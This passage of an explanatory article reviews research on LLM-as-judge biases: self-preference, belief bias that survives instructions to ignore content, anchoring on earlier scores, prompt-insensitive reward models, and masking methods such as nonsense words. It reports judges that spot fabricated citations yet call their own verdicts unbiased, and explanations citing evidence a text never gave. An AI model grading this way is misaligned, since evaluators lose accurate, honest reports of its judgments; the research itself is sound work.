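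Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including Mahbub and Feng's, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over votes for other models' wrong answers |
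|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The reading-comprehension results come from a repeat of Mahbub and Feng's test. The two small models voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own, so they showed no self-preference. Llama-4-Scout still showed a small bias. The original study also found harmful self-preference only in the larger models. The repeat did not use DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, so it is unclear how much of that model's apparent bias would remain.

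The average of 10.4% probably makes strong judges look less biased than they are. In the last two rows, more than a third of the measured bias remains, and Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models generally showed more of it. Evaluators usually want the most capable judge they can get. Newer models are more capable than those in both studies, and if the trend has continued, they may favour themselves more.

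The baseline also assumes that the replacement answer is as bad as the one it replaces. Two answers can be wrong for different reasons, and a judge might prefer its own because it was closer to the truth. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. For open-ended tasks such as translation, they relied on other LLMs to decide which answer was worse, so those results are less certain than those for mathematics or multiple-choice questions.

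The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The behaviour Mahbub and Feng call shared belief is often the same one Roytburg and colleagues attribute to hard questions. In both accounts, a model repeats as a judge the mistake it made when answering. Whether this counts as self-preference depends partly on how the term is defined. Either way, hiding the author cannot prevent it, because the judge would make the same mistake about an answer it didn't write.

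Asking the judge to reason before it votes doesn't reliably reduce its bias toward its own answers either. When Roytburg and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's excess votes for itself rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

### Blinding in practice

The simplest precaution is to stop models from judging their own answers, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. They also suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. This should dilute one model's preference for itself, but it will not help much if the judges share a mistaken belief.

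Some evaluations still let models grade their own answers under anonymous labels. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had five LLMs rank a set of answers that included their own. The models wrote in plain text, and Khan put the answers in random order and removed stylistic markers where possible. These steps hide habits such as heavy use of headings but leave most of the wording intact. Mahbub and Feng's synonym test suggests that wording can be enough for a model to recognize its own answer.

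On a scale of 1 to 5, Claude came first with 3.49, ahead of Grok with 3.38. A fifth of each model's score came from its own rankings. If a model ranked its own answers one position too high, its score would rise by 0.2, nearly twice the gap between first and second place. Khan presents the scores as a measure of the models' preferences, not correctness, but they could still depend on how much each model favours itself.

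To check whether a source label affects grades, evaluators can grade the same text with and without it, as the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests. If the two grades differ by more than repeated grades of the same text normally do, the label is probably responsible. This check will not detect whether graders recognize the source by its style, because the style is the same both times.

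Human graders can recognise style too. For GDPval, a test released in 2025 that uses tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI asked professionals to compare AI models' work with that of human experts without saying which was which. This prevents the kind of label effect that Sun and colleagues measured. But a professional who uses chatbots every day may still recognise their prose or layout and like or dislike it for that reason.

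Si, Yang and Hashimoto went further in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked specialists in language technology to review research ideas from people and from an AI system, after an LLM had rewritten all the ideas in the same style and format. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI's ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The blinding seems to have worked, and the reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. But an LLM's style is not neutral, so the rewriting may have changed the human ideas more than the AI's.

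Hiding who wrote each idea had kept the first reviewers from favouring either side, but their ratings poorly predicted how the ideas would work in practice. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers assessed the finished projects, scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's earlier advantage disappeared.

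## Can a grader ignore content when told to?

A grader can still agree or disagree with what an author says when the author's name is hidden, and Mahbub and Feng found that LLM judges tend to favour the answer they agree with. Experiments on people and on LLM judges suggest that the easiest remedy, telling the grader to judge the writing and ignore whether the claim is true, has a limited effect.

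### People rating political arguments

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann tested how well people can separate the quality of a political argument from its conclusion. Participants first rated eight claims, such as "Abortion should be legal", from extremely false to extremely true. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. The good arguments offered strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popular opinion.

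In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants preferred good arguments, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Stating their opinions first might have made participants think those opinions were relevant, so in a second experiment half of them rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

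In a third experiment, some of the arguments contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, told 112 participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Ratings also rose by about 0.20 points with each step on a seven-point scale of how true the participant thought the claim was, so someone who thought a claim extremely true rated an argument for it about 1.2 points higher than someone who thought it extremely false.

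These comparisons make belief look more powerful than it often is, because they compare people with extreme opposing opinions. Two people who lean slightly towards and slightly against a claim are only two steps apart, which makes a difference of 0.4 points, less than the effect of quality. Quality would also have looked more important if the bad arguments had been worse. The instruction told participants what to judge but didn't tell them to set their opinions aside, so a more direct one might have worked better.

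Still, the basic pattern holds up. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found it again among 840 British adults, who rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

It can be rational to let belief affect the rating. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a Bayesian model in which prior beliefs should influence how good an argument seems. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) also point out that the quality of an everyday argument depends on its content, unlike that of a formal argument, which depends only on its form. An instruction to ignore content is therefore clear for a logic puzzle but ambiguous for a newspaper column, because a reader has to understand the evidence to judge whether it is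 relevant.

### LLM judges and a sentence about bleach

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 language models. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims, which include harmful claims, misinformation and matters of opinion. The models rated the persuasiveness of each argument from 1 to 7.

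Some of these arguments were single sentences with no support. The judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, praising the second for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although it contains neither. Human raters gave both a 1.

For every model and prompt, the negations of harmful or false claims scored higher on average than the claims themselves, by up to 3.4 points. Zahraei and colleagues report that a bare assertion could score 6 or 7 if it matched a model's training, while well-crafted arguments for the other side could score 1 or 2.

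Telling the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed did not remove its bias on harmful claims or misinformation, and neither did three other wordings of the prompt. In one version of Tulu 3, an open model, the average gap on harmful claims stayed between 2.34 and 2.44 points across all four wordings. In 35–43% of conditions, telling the judge to rate independently of its own views made the bias worse.

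Persuasiveness is an imperfect measure of form, because a judge might reasonably expect a true sentence to persuade more readers than a dangerous one. The human ratings are evidence against this explanation for the judges' scores, as are the results of two further tasks. In one, seven models graded the quality of well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In the other, they scored debates in which both speakers used the same speech structure. The table shows how many points content was worth in each task, for harmful claims and four of the judges.

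| Judge | Bare sentences: advantage of the negation | Essays: penalty for the conclusion | Debates: advantage of the true side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four judges had similar gaps on bare sentences but very different ones on essays. Llama-3.1-8B hardly penalised the essays. Perhaps some models rely on belief mainly when there is little else to grade. If so, the bleach example is close to a worst case for them. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini were more biased on essays than on bare sentences, so results on bare sentences are a poor guide to which judges will grade longer texts fairly.

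Zahraei and colleagues also analysed the explanations that eight models gave when they scored an unsupported sentence at 5 or above. In 1% of these failures, the explanation cited specific studies or institutions that the sentence never mentioned. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to scientific consensus. In the remaining 88%, it acknowledged the lack of evidence despite the high score. One judge gave a 6 to the statement that nobody can tell a person's sexual orientation from their looks or behaviour. Its explanation noted the lack of evidence but called the statement a "generally accepted truth".

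If these explanations reflect how the judges scored, the judges could detect the weakness but did not lower the score for it. A narrower question, such as whether the text offers any evidence, might therefore be more useful than asking for an overall rating. Asking for more reasoning is less promising, because it increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In OLMo-3-7B, it raised the true side's advantage in debates from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

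### Is the judge only tracking truth?

Someone could defend these judges by saying that they were right that bleach does not cure COVID-19, and that marking down dangerous falsehoods is at least a useful kind of mistake.

To test this defence, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised Anvik and another on 836 that were critical. Both copies then rated arguments for and against Anvik.

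After the praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while the scores for some strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. These are among the largest shifts, and the averages were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points.

Anvik does not exist, so none of these sentences is more accurate than another. The scores shifted toward whichever view the training documents took. The training had not simply made the model more generous, since scores for praise and criticism of Anvik moved apart. The training was intensive, with 500 passes through the critical documents, but the effect had already appeared after 100.

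The experiment cannot rule out that the judge was still tracking what it had learned to treat as true, but it does show that the judge's preference for truth is only as reliable as its training. Zahraei and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on documents praising a company would rate arguments for that company as more persuasive, even when told to judge only rhetoric.

Another result, which involves no invented people, also undermines the defence. Gemma-2-9B gave a 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and a 1 to the same sentence about white people, saying that the second version "perpetuates racism". A judge that tracked truth would have scored the two alike. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the difference to lopsided safety training. WildJailbreak, a widely used dataset, has 42 claims of white superiority for models to refuse and none of Black superiority.

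They also compared versions of Tulu 3 from successive stages of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, the gap between false claims and their negations was 2.44 points. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then fell slightly to 3.14 after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training is a standard way to make models helpful and safe, so the bias may be partly a side effect of pursuing those goals.

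### Why models confuse validity with truth

Logic provides a cleaner test than persuasion because an argument's validity depends only on its form. For example, this syllogism is valid, assuming that canines exist, even though its conclusion is false: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." Another syllogism has a true conclusion but is invalid: "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines." The premises establish only that neither dogs nor canines are cats, not that any dogs are canines. People often accept invalid arguments like this one, which psychologists call belief bias.

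Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same tendency in language models. They built 1,280 syllogisms and asked models to say whether each was valid. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, was right about every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. On invalid syllogisms, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. The researchers averaged the two gaps:

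content effect = ½ [(A_valid,true − A_valid,false) + (A_invalid,false − A_invalid,true)]

Here A is the model's accuracy on each group, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A content effect of 0 means the truth of the conclusion has no influence on the model's judgments of validity, and 1 means it determines them completely. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for syllogisms that the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid to get a "validity direction". They made a "truth direction" the same way from single statements that the model called true or false.

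The directions for validity and truth overlapped considerably. In the two main models, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Harmlessness and another comparison concept had similarities to validity between −0.17 and 0.13. Greater overlap between validity and truth also went with a larger content effect. The link appears to be causal, since adding the truth direction to a model's activations could change its verdict on a syllogism from invalid to valid.

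The researchers next tried to separate the two concepts. They calculated the average difference in activations between the validity task and the truth task, then added an enlarged version of it while the model judged validity. The content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.04 in Qwen3-14B, with no loss of accuracy. They chose the part of each model where this worked best, so the benefit might be smaller elsewhere. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial judges don't have.

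Step-by-step reasoning was about as effective, and anyone can ask for it. It reduced the content effect to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 in Qwen3-14B. The validity and truth directions stayed about as close as before, so reasoning seems to work around their overlap without removing it. Zahraei and colleagues got much worse results from reasoning, perhaps because there is a definite procedure for checking a syllogism but not for judging persuasiveness, where extra reasoning may merely justify the score.

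The cause of the overlap is less certain. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect it arises because most valid arguments in training data also have true premises. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) substantially reduced the content effect by converting syllogisms into an abstract structure.

### Stronger instructions, warnings and self-review

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could put their own knowledge aside in a much simpler task. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. In some cases the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer. This didn't make the task harder, because the judge still only had to compare two answers.

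When GPT-4o graded answers to science questions against a randomly chosen wrong reference, its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing. It often rejected answers that matched the reference. Stronger instructions reduced the fall from 48.7 points to 34.1, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. The fall almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer, so judges could evidently follow the procedure when the two did not conflict.

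A random replacement can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, so a judge might reasonably suspect a mistake. But GPT-4o also lost 22.0 points when the wrong references were plausible, and it still lost 20.2 with stronger instructions.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, reported better results from two remedies. In one, they warned the judge about a specific bias before it chose between two answers. In the other, self-review, the judge checked its first verdict for signs of the bias and then reconsidered. They tested seven biases, including bias towards authority. For that test, they added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the correct answers plain. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer.

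| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Self-review was more dependable than warnings overall, though warnings worked better against false authority. Across the three judges and seven biases, self-review improved 20 of 21 results. Warnings worsened seven of the 21, by at most 1.8 points.

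Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 authority cases. A warning corrected 62 of these, and self-review corrected 28. In the failed reviews, the model typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still declared its original verdict unbiased. As in Zahraei and colleagues' 88%, the judge identified the problem but didn't act on it.

These results do not show that a warning would eliminate belief bias. Yin and colleagues asked judges to find the correct answer and ignore superficial cues, so the judges' knowledge of the subject helped them, whereas a form-only grader has to disregard that knowledge. The evidence is mixed even for superficial cues, since Ji and colleagues found no average benefit from a prompt about style.

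In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked judges to check claims against evidence and label the evidence supporting, refuting, insufficient or conflicting. The prompt explained when to use "conflicting", told judges not to pick a side in such cases, and gave three examples of its use. Four contemporary judges still picked a side on 21–48% of the 150 claims that the dataset marks as conflicting. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

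Nobody has established how reliable the dataset's "conflicting" category is, so some of the labels may be wrong. Belief may not be the cause either. Xu suggests that training may reward a confident guess over admitting uncertainty, but did not test this.

### What newer models change

Most of the models in Zahraei and colleagues' study have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, has been superseded. The size of these models' bias is therefore weak evidence of how biased the best current judges are.

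Newer models seem better at following instructions that conflict with their beliefs. In the test where GPT-4o lost 48.7 points, GPT-5 lost 2.3. Training a model to reason at length also helps. On the same questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points and the reasoning version lost 13.8. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with prior beliefs. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 comparisons, but extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

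Some reasoning models may err in the other direction. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave models 200 short arguments, including some that formal logic accepts and most people reject. For example, formal logic lets us infer from "she must tell the truth" that "she must either tell the truth or lie." The four reasoning models mostly accepted arguments like this, as formal logic does.

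Instructions only partly changed which standard the models applied. When the prompt asked for everyday standards such as relevance and common sense, two of the reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgment. Prompts that asked for strict formal logic worked much better. These results are more encouraging for checking logical validity than for grading ordinary prose, where an evaluator needs the judge to adopt whatever standard the prompt describes.

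The age of the models does not fully explain the problem. DeepSeek v3.2 is much larger than most of the other models Zahraei and colleagues tested, yet its gap of 2.51 points on harmful claims was among the widest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less affected by padding and answer order, but one of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

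Newer models also acquire beliefs from training, so they presumably share the weakness found in the Anvik experiment, even if they control it better. Before relying on an instruction to ignore content, an evaluator can easily test a particular judge by having it grade unsupported claims and their negations under that instruction. If the scores differ as they did for bleach, the judge is still grading content.

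## How can content be hidden so that only form is left to judge?

An evaluator who can't rely on a grader to ignore content can hide some of it. The mildest methods remove a word or a number, and the most severe leave only the shape of the text on the page. Stronger masking hides more content but also leaves less form to grade.

A short example shows the effect of each method. Someone asks, "Does pasta take longer to cook on a mountain?" and a chatbot replies:

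"Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower, so pasta takes longer to cook there."

The first sentence gives the reasoning and the second gives the conclusion.

### Hiding the final answer

The conclusion of the pasta answer depends on the word "more". An evaluator could replace it with a marker, making the second sentence "Therefore, pasta needs [hidden] time in boiling water there." The grader can still see a reason followed by a conclusion, but anyone who has cooked at altitude or follows the reasoning can work out the hidden word.

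The marker that replaces hidden content should look the same in every answer. If it has one blank for each letter, a grader can easily tell a hidden "yes" from a hidden "no".

Software can find the final answer in many mathematical solutions because developers usually tell models to put it in a box. To check answers in *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) took the last boxed expression in each solution. If there was no box, they looked for a phrase such as "The answer is" or a number at the end. An evaluator could use the same rules to delete the answers.

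As in the earlier algebra example, deleting the final answer may not hide it. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, includes a solution that adds 4, 8 and 4 to get 16, then gives 16 as the final answer.

Liu and colleagues left the answer visible when they had an LLM judge the quality of reasoning. In the prompt, they described the stated answer as a claim to assess and told the LLM not to solve the problem itself or use an outside reference. The LLM scored solutions to 60 mathematics problems from 10 to 100 for completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification.

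The judge seems to have done more than check answers. Dynasor, a method of cutting the reasoning short, still got 85% of the full set of 500 problems right, but its solutions averaged only 60 for justification. Uncut reasoning got 92% right and averaged 90. The most drastic method received the highest score for conciseness (79.5) and the lowest for justification (19.8), so the judge could also tell these two qualities apart. However, the judge's instructions included looking for invalid arithmetic, which is a matter of content. The scores also don't show whether the judge followed the instruction not to solve the problems.

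### Hiding the reference material

Another option is to leave the answer intact but withhold any reference material the grader could check it against. For the pasta answer, this material could be a model answer or a cookbook page about cooking at altitude.

Gu and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. They showed the passages to the model answering the questions, but showed the judge only the question and the model's reasoning. They wanted the judge to assess whether the reasoning was logical, and thought the passages would turn its task into fact-checking. Leaving the passages out also saved computing time, since the judge had to score 16 lines of the model's reasoning for each question.

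The judge was still not grading form alone, because it was prompted to assess whether the reasoning was sound and led to "a correct, well-supported answer". Without the passages, it had to judge whether the answer was correct and well supported from its own knowledge and the reasoning itself.

It is unclear whether hiding the passages made the scores less useful. Gu and colleagues used the scores to decide which answers to trust, and this worked less well on HotpotQA than on mathematics. But scores that involved no judge also worked less well on HotpotQA, so the difference may have come from the questions themselves.

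Withholding the cookbook hides the facts only if the grader doesn't already know them. A grader who lives in the Alps will recognise the pasta answer as correct without it. The method is therefore most useful when the facts are obscure or private, as in a question about a company's internal documents.

### Hiding other graders' scores

A grader who sees a previous grade learns what someone else thought of the answer, including its content. Even an irrelevant number can influence a judgment, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were around 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

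Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether something similar happens to LLM judges. Eight judges scored the same 20 texts, which included summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt gave no history. In the second, it described the text as a revision. In the third, it also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The prompt did not disclose that the score was random.

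The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations, of which about 185,000 produced a usable score. The table compares the full-history and no-history conditions.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
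| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Every judge except Llama-3.1-8B gave significantly lower scores when given the history. The increases in pass rate for the last two models could be due to chance.

On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. The earlier score may not be the only cause of the drop, because the full-history prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the text having failed before rather than to the score. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

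Visible labels can also make mistakes persist. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that an older system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt included no history, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old, wrong label.

A warning to disregard the history prevented a loss of accuracy when GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that the older system had classified correctly, but it did not reduce the fall in scores on the summarisation task. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier grades out of the prompt. This should include any grades attached to example answers, because *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a "reference answer score bias" among the ways a scoring prompt can shift a judge's scores.

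Hiding the numbers is less helpful if graders can still read each other's opinions. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model grade the same text, discuss it over several rounds and average their final scores. They told one copy to be strict and the other to be lenient. In some runs the copies saw each other's scores and reasons, and in others only the reasons, with every number removed. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared difference from human scores on a five-point scale), averaged over six models.

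| Arrangement | Korean essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, scores visible | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores visible | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 |

Hiding the scores made the errors larger. The two judges also disagreed more, and Song and colleagues concluded that seeing the scores had helped the judges coordinate. Most of the damage came from the strict role, which lowered the scores whether or not they were visible. Song and colleagues did not test hidden scores with two neutral judges, so we don't know whether hiding them would be harmless in that case.

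The experiment is a poor test of full blinding, because a judge can infer a low score from a comment such as "this essay has no clear structure". The judge working alone saw neither scores nor comments and was the most accurate. For the pasta answer, an evaluator should therefore withhold the previous grader's remarks as well as the grade.

### Hiding the question

A grader that doesn't see the question can't tell whether the answer addresses it. The two sentences about pasta would be a good reply to the original question but a useless one to "How much salt should I add to pasta water?"

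Some reward models' scores seem to depend little on the question even when it is included, as Xu and colleagues found when they removed it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found something similar when they replaced the original prompt with a different one. In one widely used type of reward model, the reward gaps (the differences between the scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair) stayed centred on their original values after the swap, even though the answers no longer matched the prompts.

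Mao and colleagues attribute this to the data used to train reward models, in which nearly every pair of answers appears with only one prompt. A model can therefore learn to choose the preferred answer from the answers alone, and training doesn't penalise it for ignoring the prompt.

They propose splitting the reward r for a prompt x and an answer y into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-related part, r₁, depends on both the prompt and the answer. The prompt-free part, r₂, depends only on the answer and stays the same whatever the question was. The gap between two answers, y₁ and y₂, splits in the same way:

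Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂)

Many pairs of numbers could add up to the same gap, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them. Mao and colleagues require that, once the prompt-free part is gone, the model should have no overall preference between the two answers:

average over x of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂)) = ½

Suppose that a reward model scores the first answer 3 points higher than the second under one prompt and 1 point higher under another, and that the two prompts are equally likely. The prompt-free gap, which is the first answer's average lead before the question is taken into account, is then 2 points. Subtracting it leaves +1 and −1, which σ converts to probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, with an average of ½.

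A program finds Δr₂ by trying different values until the average reaches ½. The search is quick because the average always falls as Δr₂ rises. The average also gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced both answers, so a question about tax law would count for very little in a comparison of two answers about pasta.

Mao and colleagues regard a large prompt-free gap as a sign of bias, such as a bias toward long answers, and they reduce it by prioritizing training pairs where it is small. Keeping r₂ and discarding r₁ would not give an evaluator a form-only score, because r₂ could also include rewards for content. The statement that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain is true whatever the question was, so a reward for its truth could end up in r₂. Some aspects of form also depend on the question, so discarding r₁ could remove them from the score. For example,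 a two-sentence reply suits someone standing at a stove but not someone who has asked for an essay.

Other researchers try to separate such influences while training the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the model's internal representation of a text into factors sufficient to predict the reward and factors that reflect irrelevant attributes such as length. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues train a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the answer and use the decoder's errors to guide the reward model's training.

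This kind of recovery is also a problem for blinding. Most people who read the pasta answer could guess the question, and an LLM presumably could too. Hiding the question works better for a reply such as "Yes, about twice as long", which reveals little about the question.

### Replacing the words with nonsense

All the methods so far leave most of the answer readable, so the grader can still agree or disagree with it. A more severe method replaces the words that carry the meaning.

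Linguists have long used invented words to separate grammar from meaning. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko showed young children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and asked them to complete a sentence about the pair. Most said "wugs". They could not have heard the word before, so they must have applied a general rule for plurals.

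To do the same to an AI answer, an evaluator first separates content words from function words. Content words are mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, while function words include "the", "on", "because" and "therefore". Software that labels parts of speech can do most of this. The evaluator then gives each content word an invented replacement, as in the nonsense sentence about water earlier, and keeps its grammatical ending:

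"Florn grets at a lower dask on a tull because the pim vorn there is lower. Therefore, brall needs more nave in gretting florn there."

With the second sentence included, the grader can also see that the conclusion builds on the reasoning, because "florn" and "gret" appear in both sentences. So each word needs the same replacement throughout. If "water" became "florn" in one sentence and "sprock" in the next, the answer would look less coherent than it is.

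Some words are hard to classify as content or form. The example keeps "lower", "needs" and "more", so the grader can see the direction of each claim but not its subject. Replacing these words would hide more content, but it would also hide that the answer makes comparisons. Keeping them does little harm here, because the grader can't tell whether the dask should be lower or higher.

Mathematics is harder to disguise. Nonsense words can replace the apples and trains in a word problem, but no nonsense version of "4 + 8 + 4 = 16" preserves the relationship between the numbers. An evaluator could use letters, as logicians have done since Aristotle, but a grader could still check whether the algebra is correct.

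Another option is to use real words that make no sense together. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from *Syntactic Structures* (1957), is grammatical but means nothing. In this style, the pasta answer might begin "Jazz sneezes at a lower carpet on a spoon". These words do at least all appear in an LLM's training data. But a grader may still judge content by marking the sentence down for being absurd.

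### What nonsense words still reveal

Replacing the content words leaves the function words, which help identify an author. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of common words such as "upon" to work out who had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. This worked because each writer uses such words at a fairly steady rate whatever the topic.

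Efstathios Stamatatos developed this idea in *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* (2017). His method keeps the most common words in a language and replaces the letters of all others with asterisks. It would reduce the first sentence about pasta to something like "at a … on a … because the … there is …". Without this step, a program may match two texts because both are about cooking rather than because the same person wrote them. He found the method particularly helpful when the texts by known authors covered different topics from the disputed text.

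Stamatatos hid content to identify the author, but someone grading form usually wants to hide the author too. An LLM judge might recognise its own habits, such as frequent use of "therefore", even in the nonsense version of its answer, so it still shouldn't grade its own work.

It is uncertain whether LLM judges can grade such text sensibly. Gu, Liu, Song, Kapetanovic and their colleagues all let their judges read the answer's real words, so their results don't show how a judge would score the answer about florn. The closest evidence is probably the success of *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* with abstract syllogisms, but good organisation, unlike validity, has no definite right answer. People also tend to reason less well about nonsense, so a low score might reflect the grader's confusion rather than a fault in the answer.

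An evaluator could begin with a small trial. People would grade the form of some ordinary answers on subjects they know nothing about, and an LLM would grade the nonsense versions of those answers. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the evaluator would have little reason to use the method on a larger scale.

### Keeping only the layout

The most severe masks hide the function words too. Replacing every letter with an x turns the pasta answer into this:

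"Xxxxx xxxxx xx x xxxxx xxxxxxxxxxx xx x xxxxxxxx xxxxxxx xxx xxx xxxxxxxx xxxxx xx xxxxx. Xxxxxxxxx, xxxxx xxxxx xxxx xxxx xx xxxxxxx xxxxx xxxxx."

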